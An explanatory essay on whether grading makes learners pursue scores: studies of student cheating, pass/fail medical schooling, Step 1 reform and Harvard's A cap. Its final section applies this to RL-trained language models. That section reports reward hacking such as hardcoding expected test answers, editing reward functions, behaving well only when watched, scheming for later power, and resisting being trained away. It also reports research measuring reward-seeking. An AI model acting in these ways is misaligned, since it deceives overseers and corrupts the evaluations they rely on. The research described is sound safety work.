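These correlations are small. If half of a group of 200 students were keen to learn and half of the group cheated, a correlation of −0.16 would mean that 42 of the keen students cheated and 58 of the others did. For performance orientation, the gap would be only nine students. The link between performance orientation and cheating also varies between countries. Zhao and colleagues cite one study in which performance-oriented Chinese students cheated less than others and another in which performance-oriented American students cheated more. They found that national differences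 in cultural values explain some of this variation.

*Student Motivation and Academic Dishonesty* (Krou, 2019) examined a wider range of motives, also in 80 studies. Students cheated less if they were interested in the work, found it useful, felt able to do it or thought they controlled their results. They also cheated less if they had mastery goals or if their class stressed mastery. Cheating was more common among students with performance-approach goals and among those with no real motivation to study. Students can therefore cheat without being ambitious. One who sees no point in a compulsory statistics course, for example, may copy the work just to finish it.

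This evidence supports the claim that emphasizing learning discourages cheating more strongly than the claim that emphasizing results encourages it. A later meta-analysis by Krou, Carlton Fong and Meagan Hoff (2021) had mixed findings on performance goals, according to other researchers in the field.

The findings may be mixed partly because most studies ask students whether they have cheated. Fritz, González Cruz and colleagues (2023), in *Elucidating the associations between achievement goals and academic dishonesty*, pooled 33 studies with 19,787 participants. They found signs that performance goals were linked to more cheating, or a stronger intention to cheat, in studies that measured these directly, but not in studies that relied on students' reports of past cheating. Perhaps students who badly want to look able are also the least willing to admit cheating.

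Most of these studies also measured goals and cheating at the same time. *Goals, norms, attitudes, and self-efficacy as predictors of academic dishonesty* (Fritz, González Cruz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 856 German university students at the start of one semester and again at the start of the next. About 61% of those who had taken exams in person admitted to at least one kind of exam cheating during the semester, and about 30% of those with written assignments admitted to plagiarism.

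The table shows how many standard deviations more cheating the researchers would predict for a student who scored one standard deviation higher on a given measure. The first three rows adjust for the student's other goals, and the last three adjust for all the goals.

| Measured at the start of the semester | Exam cheating | Plagiarism |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting to look able | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Wanting not to look unable | −0.08 | −0.15 |
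| Wanting to do as little work as possible | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Confidence in cheating without being caught | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Believing that other students cheat | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Finding cheating justifiable | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Goals accounted for about 1% of the differences between students in cheating. Adding the belief that cheating can be justified raised this to 12% or 13%. How strongly instructors warned against cheating made no reliable difference.

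Even the small effects of wanting to look able depend on what the analysis adjusts for. Without any adjustment, that goal had almost no correlation with exam cheating (0.04) or plagiarism (−0.03). When the researchers adjusted for how much students had cheated before the semester, the only effect of goals that remained was the link between avoiding work and plagiarism. That test may be too strict, because students' goals could also have led to the earlier cheating. Finding cheating justifiable still predicted both kinds of cheating after this adjustment.

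The survey also found almost no correlation (0.02) between wanting to look able and finding cheating easy to justify, which suggests that wanting to look able doesn't lead students to make excuses for cheating. Students who wanted to avoid work found cheating easier to justify (0.21), while those who wanted to master their tasks found it harder (−0.22). Pulfrey and Butera's students may have differed because they wanted to outdo others, which isn't the same as wanting to look able.

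The students answered the surveys during the pandemic. Those who reported more plagiarism in the first survey were more likely to skip the second, so the students who cheated most are probably underrepresented.

### Watching people cheat

Fritz and several of the same colleagues also ran experiments that let them observe cheating directly. In *The Effect of Performance Goals and Evaluation Standard on Cheating*, Fritz, González Cruz and colleagues (2026) invited 238 students to try out tasks for what they called an academic aptitude test. Some of the anagrams had no solution, and some of the general knowledge questions were very hard. Partway through, the experimenter revealed a link to the answers on the blackboard for someone who had supposedly finished, then hurried out to take a phone call. Two assistants posing as participants sat behind the others and watched their screens.

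The researchers told all the students to imagine applying for a job they would really like. They told half of them to try to make a very good impression and said that a good performance could earn them up to €5 extra. Separately, they told some students that only their results mattered. They told others that their way of solving the tasks mattered most, and required them to explain how they reached their answers.

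About 38% of the students claimed to have solved an anagram that had no solution. Some of these false claims were probably honest mistakes. In a pilot study in which people copied their time and number of moves from a puzzle website, 14.7% reported figures that were too low, but 11.5% reported figures that were too high, which could only make them look worse. Still, the assistants saw 21% of the students cheat in some way, and only 7% admitted to cheating, so surveys may miss most cheating.

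The researchers then repeated the experiment online with 253 students. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no effect and 2 means the odds of cheating doubled. An asterisk marks a result whose margin of error excludes 1.

| Sign of cheating | Told to impress: lab | Told to impress: online | Only results count: lab | Only results count: online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed an impossible anagram | 1.36 | 1.02 | 1.78* | 0.99 |
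| Got a very hard question right | 0.62 | 1.76* | 1.06 | 2.13* |
| Seen cheating (lab) or left the survey page (online) | 1.79 | 1.32 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Each instruction seems to have increased cheating in some settings, but not consistently. Online, students told to impress gave more right answers, but the instruction didn't reliably make them say they wanted to look more able, so it is hard to know why. Students graded only on results might cheat more because it is easier, even if they care no more about the score. Looking up an answer takes a few seconds, while inventing a believable account of how they knew it takes longer.

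In an earlier experiment, Martin Daumiller and Stefan Janke had found that students cheated most when they both wanted to look able and knew that only results counted. The new experiments didn't clearly confirm this, and in the lab, the assistants' observations suggested the opposite. Another small experiment, with 105 trainee teachers, found that encouraging people to look able increased cheating only when they saw someone else cheat.

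The online experiment also comes close to showing that students cheat even when they have nothing to gain. It was anonymous, students knew they would never learn their scores, and those who hadn't been told to impress couldn't earn a bonus. Yet about a third or more of every group left the survey page during the hardest questions, and in most groups those who left were more likely to get an answer right. They might have wanted a high score for its own sake, but they could also have been curious about the answers or wanted to look clever to a researcher who didn't know their names.

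In the lab, nearly 9% of students said their reason for not cheating was that they wanted to find out how good they were. They wanted the score as information, and cheating would have made it inaccurate.

### Teachers who changed the answers

Some of the best evidence of cheating under pressure concerns teachers. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched the test records of Chicago's public schools for signs that teachers or administrators had tampered with pupils' answers. If a teacher fills in the same run of correct answers on several pupils' sheets, the run stands out, especially when it includes hard questions that those pupils would usually miss. The class's scores also jump that year and tend to fall back the next, because the pupils never learned the material.

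Jacob and Levitt looked for classes with both unexpected changes in test scores and suspicious patterns of answers. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators took place in at least 4% to 5% of elementary school classrooms each year. The frequency of cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

The researchers detected this cheating without relying on confessions, so their evidence avoids the main weakness of the surveys. It is also clear score-seeking, since changing an answer raises the score without teaching the pupil anything. But a teacher who rubs out a wrong answer knows that her pupil got it wrong, so she can't be mistaking the score for learning. The response to incentives suggests that she wants the score for what it brings, such as protection for her school or her job.

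### Handing the work to a chatbot

Fritz's two-semester survey took place in 2020 and 2021, when students who didn't want to write an essay had to copy a source or pay someone to write it. A chatbot can now write one in a minute. In the survey, wanting to avoid work predicted plagiarism but not exam cheating. The researchers suggest that this is because copying text saves effort, while making a crib sheet takes some. If they are right, AI tools should especially tempt students who want to avoid work, and wanting to look able may matter less.

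Secret use of a chatbot is weaker evidence that a student is pursuing grades than copying in an exam. A student who lets a chatbot write a reflective journal she finds pointless may want an A, or she may only want to pass and save time.

Teachers have tried to prevent cheating by watching students more closely. When the pandemic closed campuses, colleges spent heavily on monitoring students online, and the monitoring made students more anxious (Fong and Krou, 2021, *Motivation is a key factor in whether students cheat*). Asking students to explain their reasoning is gentler, but a chatbot can write both the answer and the explanation.

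Talking to the student afterwards may work better. In Daumiller and Janke's experiment, the students whose method counted expected to discuss it with someone after the test. Fritz and colleagues treat this as a flaw, because those students may have stayed honest only for fear of being found out. But teachers could use the same expectation with take-home essays, since a student who has to discuss her essay has some reason to understand it, even if she didn't write it.

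## What happens when grades are removed or coarsened

A teacher who makes students discuss their essays usually still has to grade them, but some schools and universities have removed grades or replaced a fine scale with pass and fail. If grades make students pursue scores, students should do so less once grades are gone, unless another score replaces them.

Removing or coarsening grades changes students' incentives immediately, so students may behave differently without valuing anything differently. It would be better evidence of changed values if students read beyond the syllabus without being rewarded for it, or kept their new habits after grades came back.

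### Pass/fail courses in medical schools

Many American medical schools have stopped giving letter grades in the first two years, when students learn mostly in classrooms. Researchers can compare these students with those who still receive letter grades because both groups take Step 1 of the United States Medical Licensing Examination.

Mayo Medical School replaced a five-level scale with pass/fail in its first-year courses, starting with the class of 2006. *The Benefits of Pass-Fail Grading on Stress, Mood, and Group Cohesion* (Rohe, Barrier and colleagues, 2006) compared that class with the one before it. At the end of their second year, the pass/fail students reported less stress (a median of 15 versus 21) and felt closer to their classmates (34.5 versus 30). The two classes did not differ reliably in test anxiety or Step 1 scores.

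The University of Virginia (2009) reported similar results from its medical school, where Robert Bloodgood and colleagues compared a class given letter grades with one graded pass/fail. The pass/fail students had better mental health. They also did as well in their courses and on national exams, attended as many classes and got equally good residencies, the hospital training posts that new doctors compete for. The two classes were equally stressed only in the fourth semester, when they were preparing for the Step 1 exam. Pass/fail grading seems to have relieved students only until they faced another important score.

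Students in Virginia's pass/fail class could still compete for honors, which went to the top 20%. According to *The relationship between academic assessment and psychological distress among medical students*, 70% of those who chose to seek honors felt more stressed as a result, while 92% of those who chose not to said the decision made them less stressed. Much of the relief may have come from the option to leave the competition, which is harder to do when every course gives a letter grade.

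Reed, Shanafelt and colleagues (2011), in *Relationship of Pass/Fail Grading and Curriculum Structure With Well-Being*, surveyed 1,192 students at 12 campuses of seven medical schools. At campuses with three or more grade levels, 52% of students met the criteria for burnout and 13% had seriously considered dropping out in the past year, compared with 41% and 7% at pass/fail campuses. Both gaps remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and recent life events. But only four campuses used pass/fail, and schools that give up grades may also treat their students better in other ways.

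Spring, Robillard and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of pass/fail grading on medical students' well-being and academic outcomes*, found nine relevant papers published by 2010. All four that measured wellbeing reported an improvement with pass/fail grading, and none of the five with objective academic results found a significant difference. The evidence is still fairly weak. Iyer, Hayes and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research again in *Should Medical School Grading Be Tiered or Pass/Fail?*, but none of the papers they found ranked highly on standard measures of quality, according to David Hirsh of Harvard Medical School on the Academic Medicine Podcast's *Navigating the Shadow Economy of Effort*.

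Step 1 scores can't show whether students worked less in their courses, because everyone had a strong reason to study for Step 1. A grading change at the University of California, San Diego, medical school provides better evidence. The school made its second-year courses pass/fail by dropping honors, and otherwise kept them the same. *Evaluating a grading change at UCSD school of medicine* (McDuff, McDuff and colleagues, 2014) compared the 117 students affected with 243 from the two previous classes. Exam scores fell between the first and second years in every class, but by 3.25 percentage points in the pass/fail class and 1.65 in the others. The extra drop is about 0.3 standard deviations, which is quite large for a change in schooling, yet Step 1 scores were no lower.

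These students seem to have worked less for exams where a few more marks no longer earned them anything, but as hard as ever for the exam that still counted. One would expect this if the reform changed their incentives but not their values.

Pass/fail grading can also change what examiners do. In 2018, Aalborg University in Denmark switched some medical exams from a seven-step scale to pass/fail and others from pass/fail to the scale. *Pass/Fail Versus Tiered Grades and Academic Performance in Undergraduate Medical Education* (Modrau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports that students failed 3.3% of the pass/fail exams and 2.0% of the graded ones. The difference was no longer reliable when the researchers counted the lowest passing grade as a fail. They suggest that examiners who can't give a weak student a very low pass may fail the student instead. Grades on the final licensing exam didn't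 change.

### When Step 1 became pass/fail

Step 1 of the US medical licensing exam was meant to help state authorities decide who could practice medicine, but residency programs came to rely on its three-digit score to choose among applicants. Since January 26, 2022, results have been reported only as pass or fail. The exam still has a numerical pass mark, so a score must be calculated, but neither residency programs nor students who pass see it. This makes Step 1 a rare real example of a hidden grade. A student who is sure of passing gains nothing from a higher score, though she may still benefit from knowing more medicine.

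More students have failed since the change. USMLE's *Performance Data* gives these percentages of people who passed at their first attempt:

| Year | US MD programs | US osteopathic (DO) programs | Schools abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 98 | 96 | 87 |
| 2021 | 96 | 94 | 82 |
| 2022 | 93 | 89 | 74 |
| 2023 | 92 | 87 | 72 |
| 2024 | 91 | 86 | 73 |
| 2025 | 93 | 89 | 75 |

Canadian schools count with the American ones until 2024 and with schools abroad in 2025.

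Part of the drop in pass rates came from a higher pass mark, which rose from 194 to 196 when the exam became pass/fail, according to the AMA's *As USMLE Step 1 pass rates dip, take these study tips*. Denton and Gray (2026), in *Change in Medical Student Preparation for USMLE Step 1*, call this the primary explanation, but the change is probably too small to account for most of the drop. In earlier studies, Step 1 scores had a standard deviation of roughly 20 points. If scores follow a bell curve and 4% of students score below 194, about 5% will score below 196, but the failure rate in MD programs rose from 4% to 9% by 2024. The pandemic probably explains some of the rest, since pass rates had already begun to fall in 2021 and recovered a little in 2025.

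Students also prepared differently. Denton and Gray counted the practice questions completed by students in a program that Ochsner Health runs with the University of Queensland. These students must pass a readiness test in early November before they take Step 1 in December or January. The table shows the average number of questions per student among those who passed.

| Period | Scored Step 1 (2019–2021) | Pass/fail Step 1 (2022–2024) |
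|---|---|---|
| July to October | 2,031 | 2,553 |
| November and December | 1,702 | 1,088 |
| Total | 3,733 | 3,641 |

The later students did almost as many questions in total, so they hadn't simply become lazier. But they cut back once the readiness test suggested they would pass, just when earlier students had been speeding up. The program's first-time pass rate fell from 97% to 93%, although few students failed in either group (8 of 256 earlier and 14 of 193 later).

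This is some of the better evidence that students want high scores as a means to something else. If the earlier students had done 965 questions in December because they valued a high score for itself, hiding the score should have made little difference. The comparison is imperfect because the pandemic disrupted the two groups' studies at different stages.

*Comparison of Medical students' preparation for the United States Medical Licensing Examination* (Prasad, Perez and Carnevale, 2025) reports a similar change at Nova Southeastern University in Florida. After Step 1 became pass/fail, students reported studying for fewer weeks. Most reported studying six to ten hours a day, while ten to twelve hours had been more common before the change. Average practice scores didn't differ reliably, but the lowest scores tended to be lower. Most students may have cut unnecessary work, while a few may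 have misjudged how much they needed to pass.

### Where the competition went

Residency programs still had to choose among applicants. Eric Warm, who runs one in Cincinnati, told the Academic Medicine Podcast that he had received 3,000 applications the previous year. *Pass/Fail Grading and United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) Step 1 Reform* (Khorsand Askari, Wunderly and Shabpiray, 2026) reports that program directors in several specialties expected to rely more on Step 2 Clinical Knowledge, a later exam that still has a numerical score, and on grades from clerkships, students' periods of work in hospitals.

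The evidence on how residency programs responded to coarser grading is mixed. *Analyzing Predictors of Interviews Across Surgical and Nonsurgical Specialties*, which used survey data from applicants between 2018 and 2024, found that Step 2 scores predicted interviews in every specialty and that clerkship honors were the strongest predictor in most.

In plastic surgery, however, Step 2 seems to have mattered less than expected. *Tipping the Scales* (Bird, Godbe and colleagues, 2025) examined 330 applications to one program. Among the 193 applicants with a pass/fail Step 1 result, strong letters of recommendation, membership in an honor society and a degree from one of the top 40 medical schools for research predicted who got a residency. Step 2 scores did not reliably predict this. They were a reliable predictor for applicants with a numerical Step 1 score, but the two groups are hard to compare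 because 67% of the applicants with numerical scores had taken a year out for research, versus 18% of the others.

Bird and colleagues see this change as a move toward judging the whole applicant. It could also mean that a student at a little-known school has lost her best chance to show her ability, since a high Step 1 score used to count wherever she studied.

Warm and Hirsh call students' efforts to stand out in other ways a "shadow economy of effort." Warm said that neurosurgery applicants at the 90th percentile listed 58 papers, abstracts and presentations. He gave no comparable figure from before 2022, so this doesn't show that pass/fail caused the competition to list more work. Applicants who add their names to work they hardly took part in are still seeking a score, because residency programs can count 58 items much more easily than they can read them. Kate Jennings, a student on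 a pass/fail track who also appeared on the podcast, said she still felt she had to excel on Step 2.

The wellbeing results are also less encouraging than those for pass/fail courses. Derby, Olson and colleagues (2025), in *Strategies for Success*, cite evidence that students were about as anxious overall after the change as before it, but less stressed in the months before their final study period. *Burnout and depression in first-year medical students across the academic year* found work-related burnout in 73.5% of students, close to the 75.6% in a study of medical students from before the change. That result can't be generalized nationally. National surveys in *A decade of evaluating burnout among American medical students using the OLBI-MS* show that second-year students' exhaustion peaked in 2021. The later improvement could equally reflect the new Step 1 or the end of the pandemic.

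One likely reason for the difference is that residency programs relied on Step 1 scores much more than on first- and second-year grades. When programs lost the scores, they had to use something else to compare applicants, and students then had to worry about that instead.

### Swedish pupils with and without early grades

Grades should affect twelve-year-olds mainly by telling them and their parents how they are doing, since twelve-year-olds, unlike medical students, are not applying for residencies. Between 1969 and 1981, Swedish municipalities could decide whether to grade pupils in sixth grade. Klapp (2014), in *Betygen i grundskolan*, used this variation to compare pupils who were graded in sixth grade with pupils who were not, looking at the grades both groups received a year later.

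In Klapp's comparison of Swedish pupils, early grades made no difference to results on average, but low achievers who received them did worse than similar pupils who hadn't. Stronger pupils therefore can't have lost much and may have gained slightly. Low achievers in Butler's experiment showed a similar pattern, losing interest as soon as they were graded. Bad grades may have put the weaker Swedish pupils off school too, although Klapp measured their results and not their motivation.

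In *Graded children*, Sjögren (2010) followed pupils born between 1954 and 1974 into adulthood. Municipalities stopped giving early report cards at different times, which let her compare children who had been graded with children who had not. There was some evidence that girls who got early grades stayed in education longer, while boys were unaffected on average. Children whose parents had only compulsory schooling were more likely to finish high school if they had been graded. Sons of university graduates were less likely to get a degree if they had been graded, and they earned less.

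Nguyen, Mergele and Zierow (2020), in *Sweden's School Reforms to Postpone First Grade to Middle School*, read Sjögren's results as favoring early grades for children with low ability or from poorer families. This reading and Klapp's finding could both be right, although they seem opposed. Parents who left school at 15 may not realize how far their son could go in mathematics until they see a good grade. A low grade could discourage a girl for a year but also prompt her teachers to give her the help she needs to finish school.

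Grades can change a child's future by giving the family information, without making the child want grades. Swedish municipalities chose whether to keep grades, so those that kept them may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't fully adjust for. Sweden brought back sixth-grade grades in 2012, according to the economist Luca Facchinello.

### First terms and whole colleges without grades

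In 2026, the University of Michigan decided to drop grades in students' first semester to improve their mental health. Wellesley College also keeps first-term grades off the transcript. Why Evolution Is True's *To improve student mental health, University of Michigan decides to deep-six grades* (2026) quotes a student named Louth who earned all A's except for one B in his first semester. He doubted he would have worked as hard under pass/fail, but thought he would have learned more without the pressure.

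The blog asks how Louth could know that. He probably can't, but the two claims are compatible. A student may learn more from half an hour on a question that has been bothering her than from an hour memorizing definitions for a quiz.

Derek Peterson, a history professor at Michigan, expects the change to let students explore subjects more freely. Suppose a student has always avoided physics for fear of a B. If she takes it in a term when a B can't hurt her, that shows the grade had been putting her off, but perhaps nothing more. If she takes more physics the next year, when grades count again, that term may have changed what she cares about, or at least shown her she is better at it than she thought.

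Some colleges replace grades with written evaluations throughout a degree. *The Impact of Grades on Student Motivation* (Chamberlin, Yasué and Chiang, 2023) compared students at colleges with different grading systems. According to Learning and the Brain's *True/False*, one college gave only grades, another gave only narrative feedback and two used both, and the researchers also interviewed students at one of the mixed colleges. Grades were linked to more anxiety and to avoiding hard courses. Students at colleges with narrative evaluations had more intrinsic motivation, even after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

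This is the most direct evidence from any of these reforms that students without grades care more about the work itself. But students who apply to a college without grades are probably unusually interested in learning already, and statistical adjustment is unlikely to correct for this fully. The evaluations also gave students usable advice, as Butler's comments did, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from removing grades.

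Individual teachers sometimes try "ungrading," in which they comment on work during the term but give no grade until the end, often letting students help decide it. Students may think about grades less often, which could make the course more enjoyable. But the final grade counts as much on the transcript as any other, so students have the same reason to want a good one.

### Harvard's cap on A's

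Harvard's faculty went the other way in May 2026. They voted 458 to 201 to limit A's in each undergraduate course to 20% of the students plus four, starting in fall 2027. There is no limit on A-minuses or lower grades. The extra four make a big difference in small classes:

| Students in the course | Most A's allowed | Share of the class |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 80 | 20 | 25% |
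| 150 | 34 | 23% |

Harvard's faculty approved the cap mainly because an A no longer meant much. A's made up two-thirds of letter grades, although the student handbook reserved them for "extraordinary distinction," according to Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*. They had made up about a third in 2010, according to Axios' *Harvard votes on limiting "A" grades* (2026), and supporters expect the cap to bring them back to roughly that level.

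Stuart Shieber, who chaired the committee behind the proposal, called grade inflation a collective-action problem. A professor who grades strictly while her colleagues don't puts her students at a disadvantage and may lose some to easier courses. Amanda Claybaugh, the dean of undergraduate education, argued that Harvard owed students grades that show them their strengths and weaknesses and show employers and admissions committees where they excel. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in Fortune's *Harvard admits it was too easy to get A grades, vows crackdown* (2026), said grade inflation had been "dumbing down our courses."

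Critics objected to an arbitrary quota and to professors' loss of freedom in grading, according to GBH's *Harvard limits number of students who get A grades* (2026). Students were much more hostile than the faculty. The College Investor reports that about 85% of respondents to a February student association survey disapproved. Instructors can avoid the cap by grading a course only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The faculty voted 364 to 292 against adding a "satisfactory-plus" grade, which would have given students in those courses something to compete for.

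The students' objections are understandable, because under the cap one student's A can keep a classmate from getting one. Achievement goal theorists would expect this to make students think more about outdoing each other. Mayo's students felt closer to their classmates under pass/fail, and Harvard's may feel somewhat less close under the cap. The damage should be limited, because anyone who misses an A can still get an A-minus.

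But a scale on which two-thirds of grades are A's also has drawbacks. It works a bit like pass/fail, because strong students can't distinguish themselves through excellent coursework. To impress a law school, they have to do something else, much as residency applicants pile up abstracts. Making A's scarcer may draw some of that effort back into coursework. It may also lead students to put effort into pleasing whoever grades the course, and we couldn't tell from grades alone which had happened.

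The cap also gives students a reason to choose small classes, or classes where they expect weaker competition. To address this, Harvard voted 498 to 157 to award honors and prizes by students' average percentile rank in their courses instead of their grade averages. According to a repost by ACTA, an advocacy group, the committee meant the ranking to stop students from avoiding large or difficult courses. But the ranking won't appear on transcripts, so students who mainly care about what employers see will still have a reason to choose a seminar of ten, where they have a better chance of an A, over a lecture of 150. Cornell's experience with published medians suggests that many students will notice this difference.

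Harvard's reform and Michigan's may be compatible. The medical school results suggest that dropping grades helps most early in a degree, when outsiders have little use for them and a small loss of effort does little harm. Later on, employers and graduate schools will need some way to compare applicants, and course grades may be a better basis than a famous university or a long list of activities. Students would still work partly for the grade, but more of that work might go into learning the subject.

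## Whether models trained on graded outcomes pursue the grader's verdict

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, also learn from scores. A model first learns to predict text by practicing on huge amounts of it. Developers then use reinforcement learning (RL) to make it more likely to repeat answers that a grader scored highly. As with human learners, the worry is that the model will pursue the grader's verdict instead of good work.

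### How a score changes a model

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes a model that answers short factual questions or says "I don't know." The model gets 1 if the grader accepts its answer, 0 if the grader rejects it and 0.5 for "I don't know," so answering earns a higher average score than "I don't know" only if the model is right more than half the time. In some runs the grader checks an answer key. In others the grader is another AI model, which judges whether the answer is correct from the question and answer alone.

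A model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which determine how likely it is to give each possible answer. Policy-gradient training changes the weights after each answer. The basic rule is:

Δθ = α (R − b) ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

θ stands for the model's weights, x for the question and y for the answer the model gave. πθ(y | x) is the probability of that answer, and ∇θ log πθ(y | x) is the direction to move the weights to make that answer more likely. R is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and α sets the size of the step.

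Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" four times. It says Canberra once, Sydney once and "I don't know" twice, so its rewards are 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.5. The reward minus this average, R − b, is +0.5 for Canberra, which becomes more likely, and −0.5 for Sydney, which becomes less likely. It is 0 for "I don't know," so those attempts don't change the weights. If the grader wrongly treated Sydney as the capital, the same rule would train the model to say Sydney.

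The reward is only a number that multiplies the update to the model's weights. A student usually sees her mark, but the score need not appear in the model's input. Training makes the model tend to produce answers the grader accepts, but the update formula doesn't determine what the model is trying to do when it produces them.

### Why reward might not become the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning will not usually make reward a model's main goal. He calls a model a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses to get the reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without getting the reward.

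Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot is processing trash and cans at those moments, so each press strengthens habits such as moving toward trash. Later the robot works out that the button controls its training. It could press the button itself, but its training has never strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of button presses. If it already cares about tidying, it also has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to care about buttons and leave trash on the floor.

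Turner disputes the common objection that training should produce models that want reward because it selects for models that get a lot of it. Turner argues that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favors wanting reward, wanting the goal and wanting red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people have other goals.

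Some theorems guarantee that an RL system will find the behavior with the highest reward, but they assume the system explores much more than any real system does. Someone who has never tried cocaine might find it extremely rewarding, but that doesn't make her seek it out.

The robot example works partly because the robot starts training without any concept of reward. A language model has already been trained on text about graders and RL. If its reasoning includes "the grader will probably test this with an empty list" and its answer then scores well, the update can strengthen that kind of reasoning along with the code. Turner wrote in 2022 that he hadn't yet analyzed pretrained language models. He has since said that their knowledge of reward makes reward optimizers more likely than he had thought, though he still doesn't expect RL to produce one spontaneously.

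### Why it might

Turner also conceded that training on many different tasks could strengthen a model's thoughts about reward. Working out what will score well helps with both solving mazes and writing sonnets, whereas maze-solving skills are of little use for sonnets.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, agrees that the training process alone doesn't settle what a model will want. He still thinks goals close to reward are a natural guess, because they lead to high scores and because developers can detect and penalize many of the alternatives. His example is a model rewarded for collecting gold coins. The table shows what models with different goals would do, and its last column extends his example.

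| What the model wants | Coins are the only gold objects | Gold cupcakes are easier to reach | The model can edit its coin count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold coins | Collects coins | Collects coins | Collects coins |
| Anything gold | Collects coins | Collects cupcakes | Collects coins |
| A high score | Collects coins | Collects coins | Edits the count |

Developers can get rid of the model that pursues anything gold by adding cupcakes to its training, because it will then score badly. This doesn't work on the model that pursues a high score, because it scores at least as well as the others in every column. If the count is editable, training favors it over the others.

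In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Alex Mallen extends the argument to other goals. A fitness-seeker is a model that pursues its own success under selection, or something closely tied to it, and reward is only one possibility. In a task with several steps, basic policy-gradient training reinforces each action in proportion to its return, the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones discounted:

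Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

If the discount factor γ is 0.5, five points three steps from now count for 5 × 0.125 = 0.625, less than one point now. A model that pursued the return on its current action would take the single point, while one that pursued total reward would wait for the five. Language models usually get one score at the end of a task, in which case both goals lead to the same behavior. Another kind of fitness-seeker pursues influence over how the model behaves once it is in use, and would give up reward to avoid being trained away.

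Mallen thinks these goals are plausible because each is simple and applies in every training task, so training might reinforce it in all of them. The same is true of a "schemer," which does well in training in order to gain power later for some other purpose. But a schemer also has to keep reasoning about why doing well serves that purpose, and training may erode this extra reasoning because the tasks don't require it. Mallen isn't certain of any of this. A model could also score well through a mix of narrower motives, which is closer to what Turner expected.

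So far, the dispute rests mostly on intuitions about which thoughts training would strengthen. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements might eventually replace some of those intuitions.

### Cheating without caring about the score

Models often cheat on programming tasks, for example by writing the answers that the tests expect directly into the code. Some people took this behavior, called reward hacking, as a refutation of Turner. He replied in 2025 that these models find unintended solutions to the task but don't try to maximize the reward signal itself. He pointed to an experiment in which Anthropic nudged its model Claude toward rewriting its own reward function, and Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

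Reward hacking is also different from reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of each combination:

| | Takes an unintended shortcut that scores well | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasons about what will score well** | Writes the expected answers into its code because it thinks this will score higher | Considers this, but decides that a grader would probably catch it |
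| **Doesn't reason about scoring** | A simple game-playing agent spins its boat in circles to collect points | Solves the problem without thinking about the grader |

A model that expects a grader to catch it cheating may behave well only while it thinks someone is checking. Its cheating rate alone doesn't establish whether it is seeking reward. In tests for Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while the news site InternetUA (2026) reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

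If models cheated because they had a general goal of getting reward, a model that learned to cheat on one task should readily cheat on others. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested this with four games, each with a different loophole, such as a score field the model could alter. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes, but their tricks carried over to other settings only in limited ways. At least in these games, the models seem to have learned a set of habits rather than a single goal.

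### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

A better test is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behavior changes to match. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, ran such a test with OpenAI in July 2026.

The obvious way to change a model's belief about what the grader rewards is to put that belief in the prompt. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asks a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentions a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4. But other models recognize such hints as a test and do what the user asked because they think the evaluators want that, which could also be reward-seeking.

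Højmark and colleagues therefore instilled the beliefs by training the models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts about what the grader rewards. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the models had no behavior to copy from them.

Their first version had a flaw. A model that learned the grader liked a certain style of code might use that style because it assumed users liked it too. In a preliminary test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that a fictional European law favored one style. It adopted the style after concluding that the leadership must support the law.

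The researchers solved this by making the grader disagree with someone else. One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. Another copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the copies:

Grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users don't) − (rate when users prefer them and the grader doesn't)

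The gap is positive if a model follows the grader, negative if it follows users, and near zero if it ignores both.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method always identified whom each version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please the user leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to imperfect training, since the original model already favored the grader. They may be right, but a bias in the documents could also have contributed. A change in the gap from one version of a model to another is therefore better evidence than the size of any one gap, because both versions were given the same documents.

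### A promise to a supervisor

The researchers mainly studied o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. They used four checkpoints, versions saved at different points in an RL run that aimed to make the model more capable. These checkpoints had received no safety training.

On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the checkpoints favored the grader more as training went on, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or the fictional law. The gap changed much less when the documents set two of those three against each other. Later checkpoints are therefore unlikely to have just been better at absorbing documents, since that should have widened every gap. The increase was clear on short Python problems and weaker or uncertain on some of the other tasks.

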